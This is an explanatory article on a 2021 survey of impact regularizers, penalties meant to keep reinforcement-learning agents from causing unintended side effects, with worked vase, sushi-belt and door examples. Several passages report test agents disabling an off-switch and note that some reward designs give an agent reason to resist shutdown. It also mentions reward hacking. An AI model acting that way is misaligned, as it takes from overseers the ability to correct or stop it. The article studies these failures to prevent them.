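# Impact Regularizers and Their Unsolved Problems: The 2021 Paper by Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans

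## What an impact regularizer is and what the paper examines

An impact regularizer is a penalty that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward so that the agent changes its surroundings no more than its task requires. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans examined the choices a designer must make when building such a penalty and argued that each leaves problems open.

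The usual example is an agent that has to cross a room as quickly as possible, with a vase on the shortest path that will break if the agent walks into it. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues described a robot that has to move a box across a room, and wrote that it will probably knock over the vase if it is rewarded only for moving the box.

At each time step t, the environment is in some state s_t, which includes the positions of the agent and the vase and whether the vase is whole. The agent picks an action, here a step in some direction. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward n steps away by γ^n. The value function gives the total discounted reward an agent can expect from a given state onward, and an optimal policy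 maximizes that total. The no-op is doing nothing for one time step. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give it the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent gets a reward of 1 for arriving, γ is 0.9, the straight path through the vase takes six steps, and the detour around it takes eight. The straight path is worth 0.9^6, about 0.53, and the detour 0.9^8, about 0.43. Because there is no penalty for breaking the vase, an agent with an optimal policy breaks it to save two steps. The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change to the environment that the designer did not intend and the reward function did not rule out.

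Side effects also occur outside thought experiments. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal feces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house.

### The task and everything else

A designer can stop the robot from breaking the vase by giving it a negative reward for doing so. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that a designer can identify and penalize every such disruption in advance.

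In their workshop slides, Lindner and colleagues divide the difficulty into what the agent should do and what it should not do. The paper turns these into two parts of the reward. The task part, R^task, covers the job, and the environment part, R^env, covers how the agent should behave in its surroundings whatever the job is. Designers tend to get the task part roughly right because they built the agent for that task. The environment part has to cover everything else that could go wrong, and designers leave many of those things out. The reward that designers write down, R_spec, contains the pieces of both parts that they managed to specify.

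Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, had already connected this to the frame problem, a difficulty in artificial intelligence that goes back to John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes. Anyone who describes an action to a reasoning program must state what stays the same as well as what changes. If they state only that a cup moves, the program cannot conclude that the table is still there. People who formally verify software must likewise specify the many quantities that a program leaves unchanged.

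A designer who cannot write out R^env may still be able to approximate it by using an assumption that Lindner and colleagues take from the same paper. The assumption is that people have already arranged the place they live in to suit themselves before a robot starts work there. In an example from Shah and colleagues, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vases, which are all intact. Relatively few of the ways Alice could have moved about the room would have left them intact, so the robot can infer that she cares about them. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a visitor who walks into a room and finds an elaborate house of cards. The visitor has never seen one before and has no evolved instinct about them, but can infer that someone cares about it, because nobody would take that much trouble over something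 they did not care about.

If the world is already arranged in this way, a large change is more likely to do harm than good. R^env then mostly concerns what to leave alone, and Lindner and colleagues accept a penalty on large changes as a "coarse approximation" of it.

Shah and colleagues had some evidence of how coarse this is. They used the assumption differently, in an algorithm that infers what Alice wanted from the state of the room, and compared it with two penalties on change. In the plain vase room, the agent avoided the vase under all three methods. Another room held a toy train that stops after ten steps without a fresh battery. In the harder version of this test, the specified reward covered only reaching the door, although Alice also wanted the train to run. Both penalties counted putting in a battery as a side effect, and both failed. The inference algorithm used the missing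 battery and the running train to infer that Alice wanted the train supplied with batteries, and its agent delivered the battery.

Then the researchers moved the vase to a spot that Alice, starting from a known corner, would never have passed. The vase being intact was no longer evidence of anything, and the agent with the inference algorithm walked over it. Both penalties still protected it. These are toy rooms with hand-coded features and known dynamics, so I would not rely on the scores, but the pattern makes sense.

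A penalty on change hinders changes that people want, but it also protects things that people's past behaviour gives no information about.

### The general formula

Lindner and colleagues write the regularized reward as

R(s_t) = R_spec(s_t) − λ · d(s_t, b)

The baseline b is the state that would hold at time t under some default or safe policy, and the designer compares the actual state with it. It is written b(s_0, s_{t−1}, t) because a designer can compute it either from the initial state and the elapsed time or from the previous state. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number. The regularization strength λ, which is zero or larger, sets how much that number weighs against the specified reward. At λ = 0, there is no penalty to discourage the agent from breaking the vase.

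In the room example, d could be 1 on the step when something breaks and 0 on every other step. If the vase breaks on the third step of the straight path, that path is now worth about 0.53 − 0.73λ, while the detour is still worth 0.43. The agent therefore takes the detour if λ is above roughly 0.14.

Krakovna and colleagues pair the vase with an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs. Suppose the omelette gives a reward of 1 on the sixth step and the eggs break on the third. Cooking is then worth 0.53 − 0.73λ and standing idle is worth 0, so the agent cooks as long as λ is below about 0.73. A λ between 0.14 and 0.73 therefore protects the vase and still allows the omelette. They prefer a penalty to a hard constraint because a rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette, however much anyone wanted it.

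The calculation includes an unstated choice to penalize the agent for the breakage only once. Some baselines would penalize it again at every later step.

Krakovna and colleagues divided the penalty in this way, observing that the baseline and the deviation measure "can be chosen separately". This lets a designer trace a fault to its source. Offsetting, in which an agent undoes the effects of its own earlier actions to return to the baseline, comes from the choice of baseline. If an agent receives the same penalty for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one, the fault lies in the deviation measure. Lindner and colleagues adopt the division because it fits most proposals in the literature and lets them examine each component separately.

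### Earlier forms of the idea

Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2015, not online until 2017) considers a more alarming agent than a clumsy robot. A very powerful AI with the goal of filtering spam could achieve it by shutting down the internet. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed making the AI's total effect on the world small, whatever its goal, instead of adding more and more safety clauses to the goal. They wrote its utility as U = u − μR, where u is the utility from the task, R is the penalty, and μ is the penalty's weight (λ in Lindner and colleagues, β in Krakovna and colleagues). They also wanted an upper limit on u and none on R, so that no gain on the task could outweigh an arbitrarily large impact. The general formula of Lindner and colleagues has no such limit built in.

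Armstrong and Levinstein used as their baseline the world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. To make that world a real possibility, they imagined the starting signal passing through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna credited them with introducing the comparison with inaction. Later work used a slightly different baseline, a world in which the agent is present but does nothing. Lindner and colleagues point out that the two worlds can differ, since the mere presence of an agent may influence its environment.

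Amodei and colleagues applied the proposal to ordinary machine learning. Their simplest version penalizes the distance between the present state and the initial one, but they noted that it would make the agent resist every change, including natural changes and those made by other agents. They suggested comparing the outcome with that of a very passive policy instead. They also warned that the penalty depends heavily on how the designer represents the state, since a spinning fan can count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one.

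Neither paper had a worked-out deviation measure backed by experiments. Such measures came later with relative reachability, which tracks how easily the agent can still reach each possible state, and attainable utility preservation, which tracks how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. By 2021 there were enough proposals to justify a critical survey.

### The scope of the survey

Lindner and colleagues consider only side effects that would still occur if an oracle supplied an optimal policy for the given reward. The broken vase qualifies because breaking it is part of the best available plan. Amodei and colleagues also describe a cleaning robot that puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet while experimenting with mopping strategies. This example does not qualify because the accident results from the learning process, a problem researchers call safe exploration. More training may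 stop the robot from putting the mop in the outlet, but it would only make the robot break the vase more reliably.

The restriction also leaves out some cases in the broader survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues. They describe self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road, because they lacked the knowledge that edging forward would startle the birds into moving. The reward did not cause the problem, since an optimal policy would have edged forward.

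The paper's introduction uses "side effects" broadly enough to include the behaviour of agents that exploit a video game to get a high score without doing what the designer wanted. Amodei and colleagues classify such cases separately, as reward hacking, and a penalty on changes to the environment would not obviously prevent them. The rest of the paper deals with vases, cars and chemical plants, where the problem is at least the kind that such a penalty is meant to address.

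The three authors contributed equally. David Lindner was at ETH Zurich, Kyle Matoba at the Idiap research institute and EPFL, and Alexander Meulemans at the Institute of Neuroinformatics of the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich. Lindner also worked on the rival approach of inferring preferences from the state of the world. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and Abbeel, 2021) extended that approach from gridworlds, the small grid-shaped test environments common in this field, to simulated physical tasks.

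Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans posted the survey in January 2021 and presented it on 8 February at SafeAI, an online workshop of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. According to Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021), in *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)*, the workshop accepted 13 of 44 submissions as full papers, including this one, and at least two reviewers read each submission.

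The paper relies on worked examples and other researchers' published results, and contains no experiments. This evidence is enough to show that a given penalty can fail, but not to estimate how often it will fail in a particular application.

The paper covers the design decisions in the order a designer faces them. The baseline comes first because differences can only be measured against some state. The deviation measure d comes next and determines which differences count and how much. The strength λ is chosen last, after both, because it converts the units of d into the units of the reward as well as weighing caution against the task. In practice, designers often find λ by trial and error.

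## Choosing the baseline: safe defaults and offsetting

Most impact regularizers use one of three baselines. The starting-state baseline is s_0, the state in which the agent began. The inaction baseline is the state that would hold now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would hold now if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action, so a designer computes it from s_{t−1} instead of s_0. The starting-state and inaction baselines are the same until the environment changes on its own.

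### The sushi belt

Krakovna and colleagues built a small gridworld to show what goes wrong when the starting state is used as the baseline. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after every action, and a hungry person eats it at the end of the belt. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which it can do equally fast whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt on the way.

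Once the person has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so a penalty measured from s_0 penalizes the agent for the loss. The agent can avoid this by taking the sushi away before the person eats it. Lowering the penalty by stopping changes that the agent did not cause is called interference. The inaction baseline removes the incentive to interfere, because the person also eats the sushi in the world where the agent does nothing.

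### The vase on the belt

If a vase replaces the sushi on the belt, it will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets its reward for taking it off. The designer wants the agent to take the vase off and leave it off. But the vase breaks under the inaction baseline, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent does best by taking the vase off, collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting.

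Suppose the reward is 50, an episode lasts 20 steps, there is no discounting, and the penalty is 1 for each step on which the vase's situation differs from the baseline. An agent that rescues the vase at step 3 and then leaves it alone is penalized for 18 steps and ends with 50 − 18 = 32. An agent that puts the vase back after two penalized steps ends with 50 − 2 = 48. Lowering the penalty does not help. With a penalty of λ per step, the totals are 50 − 18λ and 50 − 2λ, so putting the vase back scores higher for every λ above zero.

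Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the stepwise baseline to remove this incentive. Lifting the vase off the belt incurs a penalty of 1, because a no-op would have left it there. Doing nothing afterwards matches the baseline, so it adds no penalty, while putting the vase back adds another 1. The agent now earns 49 if it leaves the vase off the belt and 48 if it puts it back.

### What the experiments found

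Krakovna and colleagues trained agents in both environments with tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for every action in every state. They combined the three baselines with three deviation measures: relative reachability (RR), attainable utility, and unreachability, which is how hard it is to return to the baseline state itself. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, the last 1,000 without random exploration, and had a perfect model of what a no-op would do. For each combination, they tried eight values of β (their λ) between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that performed best over the last 100 episodes. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds and scaled them so that 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one.

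They chose β using a performance score that the agent never saw and that a designer would not have outside a gridworld. This method favours the penalties, so the penalties' failures are more informative than their successes.

On the sushi belt, relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with the other two baselines. Unreachability did not cause interference even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent could never return to the starting state. The penalty was therefore at its maximum whatever the agent did, so it had no influence on the agent's choice.

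Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues later found the same pattern in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), which gave the agent a bonus for staying able to do other tasks. Without a baseline, the agent took the sushi in every episode, and with an inaction baseline it never did. When a neural network approximated the bonus, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 times with the inaction baseline.

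In the vase environment, every penalty did well with the stepwise baseline. With the inaction baseline, discounted RR and discounted unreachability scored 0, meaning the agent rescued the vase and then put it back. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 in this environment and 0.8 on the sushi belt. These two environments therefore test for harm that the penalty itself introduces and give no evidence about how much harm it prevents.

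Undiscounted RR avoided offsetting even with the inaction baseline, as long as it penalized only losses. It measures whether the agent can still reach a state, however long that takes. An agent that has lifted the vase off the belt can still put it back, so it has lost no reachable states and has no penalty to offset. Discounting brings offsetting back because it penalizes the extra steps that reaching some states would now take. Penalizing gains as well as losses also brings it back, because the rescue then always incurs a penalty.

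The reasoning applies beyond this gridworld to any deterministic environment. No action there can make an unreachable state reachable, so under undiscounted RR an agent can never recover lost reachability by undoing what it did. The drawback is that the penalty ignores every reversible change, including one that would take a year to reverse.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

The stepwise baseline is safe only if a moment of inaction is harmless. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing probably leads to a crash. The inaction baseline is no safer if the agent takes over from a human at speed, because the car is already moving in the initial state s_0. They conclude that a baseline should represent a safe policy, and that finding one for continuous control tasks is an open problem researchers must solve before using impact regularizers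 there.

Krakovna and colleagues had already raised the driving case, using a car on a winding road. If the default at every moment is a crash, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. A measure that penalizes gains also penalizes the agent for each turn of the wheel that keeps the car on the road.

In their 2020 paper, though, Krakovna and colleagues did not require the baseline to be safe. In their view, it represents "what happens by default", and if doing nothing ends badly, the agent did not cause the outcome. That is right for the person eating sushi but hard to accept for a driver, because an agent that takes the wheel and then does nothing has caused the crash.

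Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, a world in which the AI is never switched on, handles the handover better because the human would still be driving. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish that world from inaction by giving the environment without an agent its own transition probabilities, separate from those for any action. They use it to judge an agent's performance, which they call detrimental if it is worse than what would have happened without the agent. If the same world were used as the baseline for a penalty, it would bring back the incentive to return the vase to the belt.

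A designer might instead compare the agent's effects with a good world, for example one without cancer. The post *low impact versus low side effects* explains that this is dangerous because the agent may be unable to reach such a world, and will then choose between different ways of falling short, perhaps making trade-offs that nobody would like.

The remaining option is to write a better default by hand. For the winding road, Krakovna and colleagues suggested following the road, but noted that such a policy is hard to define independently of the task. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, accepts that defaults depend on the task and uses a contract to fix one for each action. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, and for deleting a database table it is logging the proposed change. The agent pays for the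 risk an action adds over its default and gets no refund for actions that reduce risk. The operator cannot choose the default after seeing the charge.

Chen leaves the experiments to a companion paper. The approach requires designers to list the actions the agent can take. Impact regularizers were supposed to spare designers from writing lists, but this one is much shorter than a list of everything that could go wrong. The approach suits software agents with a fixed set of tools better than it suits a car.

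### The open door

The stepwise baseline also has trouble with delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it lands, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Designers therefore add rollouts, which simulate what happens next from both the actual state and the baseline state. In this example, the rollouts assume the agent does nothing further, and they show that the vase will break as soon as the agent has let go of it.

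Krakovna and colleagues gave an example where this is not enough. An agent must open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, wind will knock over a vase inside, so the designer wants the agent to offset its own action by closing the door.

Suppose a broken vase counts as a deviation of 1 and nothing else counts. When the agent opens the door, its rollout ends with a broken vase, while the rollout for staying at home ends with an intact one, so the agent receives a penalty of 1. Once the agent is outside, the wind will break the vase if the agent does nothing, so the baseline now includes a broken vase. Walking on to the shop leads to the same broken vase and adds no penalty.

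Closing the door saves the vase, which is an improvement on the baseline. A measure that penalizes only losses adds no penalty for closing the door, but it doesn't cancel the first penalty either. The total penalty is 1 whether or not the agent closes the door, and closing it delays the reward by a step. A measure that also penalizes gains adds another penalty of 1 for closing the door. The agent leaves the door open under both measures. In the inaction baseline, the agent stays at home and the vase stays whole throughout, so a broken vase would keep adding to the penalty. With that baseline, the agent closes the door.

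*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, a forum post by Victoria Krakovna (Vika, 2020), gives a version with higher stakes. A car accelerates and then continues at constant speed toward a red light and a pedestrian. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that the collision is the default, so driving on incurs no penalty and braking probably would. Stuart Armstrong commented that this makes the stepwise penalty time-inconsistent. The collision counts against the agent's plan before it accelerates but not one step later.

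In their workshop slides, Lindner and colleagues distinguish the belt and door examples causally. Putting the vase back on the belt undoes a consequence of completing the task, while closing the door undoes something the agent did in order to complete it. The inaction baseline encourages both kinds of offsetting, and the stepwise baseline encourages neither.

### Paying for the task to stay done

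In an appendix to the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues suggest keeping the inaction baseline and changing the task reward. The agent would get a reward in every state where the task is done, such as whenever the vase is off the belt. They think it is reasonable to expect designers to specify which effects are part of the task.

In the belt example, spreading the reward of 50 over the 18 steps from the rescue to the end gives about 2.8 per step. Staying put still earns 32, but putting the vase back after two steps now earns only about 3.6, because the rewards stop. The proposal works whenever the reward per step exceeds the penalty per step.

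Lindner and colleagues object that the finished state may itself have harmful side effects, and that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent accept them. For lasting harm, this adds little to the existing problem. If the agent can clean up the side effects while leaving the vase safe, it will, because the rewards continue and the penalty falls. If it can't, it tolerates harm with a penalty of up to about 1.8 per step, the same limit as for an agent that got the 50 at once and stayed put.

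The objection is stronger for temporary harm. The agent incurs the penalty for such harm only briefly but keeps receiving reward for the finished task. Over 18 steps, it would accept temporary harm with a penalty of up to 32, and over 180 steps, up to 320.

They also point out that many tasks have no finished state and yield rewards along the way. Some of these tasks can be rewritten. For example, a delivery robot could get a reward at each step for every parcel that is still where it belongs, so it has no reason to take parcels back. But a robot that patrols a building leaves nothing behind that a designer could reward, so the objection still holds for patrolling.

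Their last objection, which is correct, is that an agent whose rewards continue after the task is done has a reason to resist being switched off. In the belt example, the agent would lose about 18 if it were shut down after step 10. An agent with an unfinished task already has such a reason, but the proposal makes that reason last after the agent has stopped being useful. If the agent instead receives a single reward of 50, it then loses 1 on every further step, so it would gain from a shutdown that stopped these losses.

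If designers cannot write a reward of this kind, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward, and using rollouts at those moments to catch delayed effects. In the belt example, the baseline restarts once the vase is safe, so the agent is penalized for putting the vase back but not for leaving it where it is. In the door example, the agent receives no reward before it reaches the shop, so it still has a reason to close the door.

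Restarting the baseline at each reward gets both examples right without rewarding the agent indefinitely. It assumes that rewards are rare and mark real progress. If a reward arrives at every step, the baseline restarts at every step and becomes the stepwise baseline, under which the agent leaves the door open. Any mess the agent has made by the time of a reward also becomes part of the new baseline, so the agent has no reason to clean it up later.

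### Protecting the consequences of the goal

Lindner and colleagues conclude that the field needs a new baseline, and they sketch one for tasks with a goal state. It requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. The task's consequences are the variables that the goal leads to. The baseline should stop the agent from interfering with those variables and allow offsetting everywhere else. They describe the consequences as the goal's children, the variables one arrow away, but indirect consequences matter too, so the rule makes more sense if it covers all of the goal's descendants.

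In the conveyor belt example, the goal is to get the vase off the belt. The vase survives because that goal is achieved, so the agent may not put it back. In the door example, the goal is to be at the shop. The vase breaks because of the open door, which comes before the goal, so the agent may close the door. The rule gives the right answer in both cases without rewarding the agent for a finished state.

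The rule gives the wrong answer when a descendant of the goal is harmful. Suppose the agent sets the rescued vase down in front of a fire exit. The blocked exit is a consequence of completing the task, so the rule bars the agent from clearing it. Lindner and colleagues raised the same difficulty against rewarding finished states. A designer could exempt harmful descendants, but would then have to specify which consequences are harmful, and the penalty was supposed to make that unnecessary.

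The proposal is also only a sketch, with no formula for the new baseline and no explanation of where the causal graph would come from. The paper leaves open how to handle tasks without a goal state, though it suggests that causal influence diagrams, which add the agent's decisions and rewards to a causal graph, might help.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, used that tool for a related purpose. They consider "delicate" parts of the environment, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as the preferences of people who use a recommendation system. When the agent evaluates an action, it calculates the reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would after a default action. The agent then has no incentive to change people's preferences, because doing so doesn't increase the calculated reward.

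This does not solve the door problem. If the designer marks the vase at home as delicate, the agent has no incentive to break or save it. Farquhar and colleagues say that their agents may still affect the delicate part as a side effect, and that the method is safe only if such accidental effects are unlikely to be bad, which is not the case for a vase in a draught. Their method also needs a default action, so the designer still has to choose a baseline.

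### Charging for the final state or a short window

Part of the problem in the belt example is that the agent is penalized again at every step for the same rescue. Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All’s Well That Ends Well*, proved that their penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, write the penalty for a step as γ·d(s_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) − d(s_t, b_t), the discounted new distance from the baseline minus the old one. When these penalties are summed with discounting, the intermediate distances cancel, leaving only γ^T·d(s_T, b_T), where T is the last step.

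With the inaction baseline and no discounting, the agent that leaves the vase off the belt receives a total penalty of 1 and earns 49. The agent that puts it back cancels its penalty and earns 50. Offsetting still scores higher, but by 1 instead of the 16 under a penalty at every step, so a bonus of more than 1 for ending with the vase safe would reverse the result. In the door example, the agent avoids the final penalty by closing the door. However, this method doesn't penalize temporary damage. An agent could cut off a building's electricity for most of an episode and receive no penalty overall if it restored the power before the end.

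Griffin and colleagues also report gridworld experiments in which their penalties prevented side effects and still let agents complete their tasks.

Naiff and Goel discuss a compromise between the inaction and stepwise baselines. The agent plans a few steps at a time and compares its plan with doing nothing from the start of that window. This gives it a reason to undo temporary effects within the window, such as an open door, but not to reverse older changes that people may have come to rely on. However, the agent doesn't account for effects that appear after the window closes. The length of the window also can't separate wanted from unwanted offsetting, because putting a vase back on a belt may take no longer than closing a door. Naiff and Goel accept this because they think unwanted offsetting over a short period may not do much harm.

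Some recent methods keep an existing baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalizes attainable utility preservation by changing how it scores actions and sets λ. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline because it penalizes each action only once and does not penalize inaction. The paper's penalty covers only negative effects, so for an agent outside the open door, closing it would neither raise nor lower the penalty.

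## Choosing the deviation measure: which changes count as harm

After choosing a baseline, a designer still has to decide how to measure the actual state's distance from it. The simplest deviation measure counts what has changed, but it can give the same score to a box pushed across a room and a box permanently jammed in a corner. Researchers have therefore mostly measured what the agent can still do after the change.

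### Losing access to states

Krakovna and colleagues start from reachability, which is how easily an agent can get from one state x to another state y:

reach(x, y) = max over policies of E[γ_r^N]

Here N is the number of steps the agent needs and γ_r is a discount factor. If γ_r is 1, reach(x, y) is simply the probability that the agent can get to y at all, however long it takes. Unreachability is then

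d_UR(s_t, b) = 1 − reach(s_t, b)

and relative reachability is

d_RR(s_t, b) = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max(reach(b, s) − reach(s_t, s), 0)

where |S| is the number of possible states. RR is the average loss of access over all states, and gains in access count as zero.

A room with two vases that nobody can repair has four possible states: both vases whole, only the left one whole, only the right one whole, and both broken. From the baseline, where both are whole, the agent can reach all four. After breaking the left vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is whole, so relative reachability (RR) gives a penalty of 2/4, or 0.5. After breaking both, it can reach only its current state, and the RR penalty is 3/4, or 0.75. The unreachability penalty is 1 in both cases, so it gives an agent that has broken one vase no reason to spare the other.

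RR still rises very slowly as more vases break. Breaking k vases scores 1 − 1/2^k, so the tenth broken vase adds only about 0.001, and a hundred broken vases score less than twice as much as one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. This could correct the slow growth.

They tested the two measures in a gridworld called Box, where a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right. The agent can then push the box back, but ends up on the other side of it. The agent therefore can't restore the starting state on either path, and unreachability is at its maximum on both. With every baseline, agents under the unreachability penalty took the short path and scored 0, the same as an agent with no penalty. Relative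 reachability (RR) penalizes pushing the box into the corner more than pushing it to the right, because the corner rules out every state where the box is not in a corner. Agents with RR took the longer path and scored close to 1.

### Keeping other goals attainable

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced access to states with the ability to pursue goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R_i. Q_i(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect from R_i if it took action a in state s and then pursued R_i as well as possible. The penalty and the regularized reward are

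penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R_spec(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where scale(s) is the sum of the Q_i(s, no-op). If the agent could collect 40 in total after a no-op, and an action changes the individual values by 4 in total, the action costs 0.1λ.

The auxiliary rewards can be random. Turner and colleagues reason that an agent that breaks a factory machine makes every goal involving that machine harder to achieve. An agent that protects many arbitrary goals will therefore probably protect the right one too, even if nobody has written it down. In one of their gridworlds, five random reward functions were enough to prevent the side effect.

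Krakovna and colleagues showed that RR and attainable utility share a general form, the value difference:

d_VD(s_t, b) = Σ_x w_x · f(V_x(b) − V_x(s_t))

For RR, x ranges over states, V_x is the reachability of x, each weight w_x is 1/|S|, and f(z) = max(z, 0). For attainable utility, x ranges over auxiliary rewards, V_x is the attainable reward, each weight is one over the number of auxiliary rewards, and f(z) = |z|. A designer can choose f separately from the other components, and this choice determines whether the penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses.

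The bonus that Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2020 for staying able to do other tasks has the formula

r_aux(s_t, b) = β · D(s_t) · Σ_i F(i) · E[γ^max(n_i, n'_i)]

F(i) is the probability of future task i, which is to reach one particular state. The agent needs n_i steps to get there from the current state and n'_i from the baseline. D is 1 at the end of the episode and 1 − γ before it, and β sets the weight of the bonus. Because the formula uses the larger of n_i and n'_i, the agent earns nothing extra for being closer to the task's state than the baseline is.

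In a deterministic environment, this bonus gives the agent the same incentives as RR. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a task takes five steps from the baseline but seven from the current state. The bonus for that task is 0.9^7, about 0.48, and the RR penalty is 0.9^5 − 0.9^7, about 0.11. The two always add up to 0.9^5, which is fixed because the inaction baseline does not depend on what the agent does. Raising the bonus therefore lowers the penalty by the same amount.

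The researchers compared the future-task bonus with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. Both protected a vase on the shortest path. In the Box environment, the agent with the reversibility reward caused the side effect in every episode, and the agent with the future-task bonus never did. They also built a puzzle in which boxes stand in the way of coins that disappear when the agent collects them. Collecting the first coin makes the starting state unreachable, so the reversibility reward no longer discouraged other irreversible changes, and the agent pushed both boxes against walls. The future-task agent went around them. With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. When a neural network approximated the bonus, the agent still caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no bonus.

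### Which part of the penalty failed

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds and then changed one part of the method at a time. In Options, the agent should not push a crate into a corner, and in Damage, it should not bump into a person. In Correction, it should not disable an off-switch that will otherwise end the episode after two steps. Offset uses the vase on the conveyor belt, and in Interference, the agent should let a pallet reach a person.

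The agents had 30 random auxiliary rewards and a λ of 0.67. They earned 1 for finishing the task. The researchers also kept a score that the agents never saw, and deducted 2 from it for the side effect. To match earlier work, the RR agent instead used a λ of 0.2, the inaction baseline and a penalty on losses only.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
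| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| RR | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, no rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

RR failed Offset because of its baseline, and AUP also failed it when using the inaction baseline. RR failed Correction because it penalized only losses. If an agent is about to be switched off, disabling the switch leaves it able to pursue more goals than doing nothing would, and a penalty on losses doesn't apply to that gain. Turner and colleagues therefore penalize gains as well, although they admit that this looks odd at first, since people don't mind an agent getting better at the right task.

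Krakovna and colleagues found the same split in an off-switch test with the inaction baseline. Relative reachability and attainable utility agents disabled the switch when they were penalized only for losses and left it alone when they were also penalized for gains. The result did not hold in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues, so it depends on how the designer models a shutdown.

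The version without rollouts failed Correction because it looked only one step ahead. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on. With Turner and colleagues' discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1, even though the difference between disabling the switch and being shut down is 250.

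Turner and colleagues expected RR to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and also penalized gains. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, states without qualification that it would, but the evidence is still how the altered AUP agents behaved. The prediction is plausible. If it is right, the tests support those two design choices but provide little evidence on whether a measure based on goals is better than one based on states.

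### Scaling up AUP

AUP is more practical than exact RR, which requires computing the reachability of every state from every other state. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. SafeLife's environments have billions of states, compared with dozens in the gridworlds. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain cells, and the side-effect score measures how much it has disturbed green cells that its reward does not depend on.

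The researchers used a single auxiliary reward. They let an agent wander at random for 100,000 steps, trained a network to compress what it had observed into one number, and used that number as the reward. They compared AUP with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, without a penalty:

- On the easiest building task, AUP had 27.8% of PPO's side effects and earned more reward.
- On a harder version with more green cells, it had 63% of the side effects and earned less reward.
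- On a task with cells that appear at random, it had 39% of the side effects and 111% of the reward.
- On a task of removing red cells, it avoided only a quarter of the side effects, for about the same reward.

A crude penalty on every cell that differed from the starting state prevented more side effects than AUP on the removal task and the harder building task, both of which change little without the agent. But the agent also earned less reward than with AUP, and it usually earned none where cells appeared at random.

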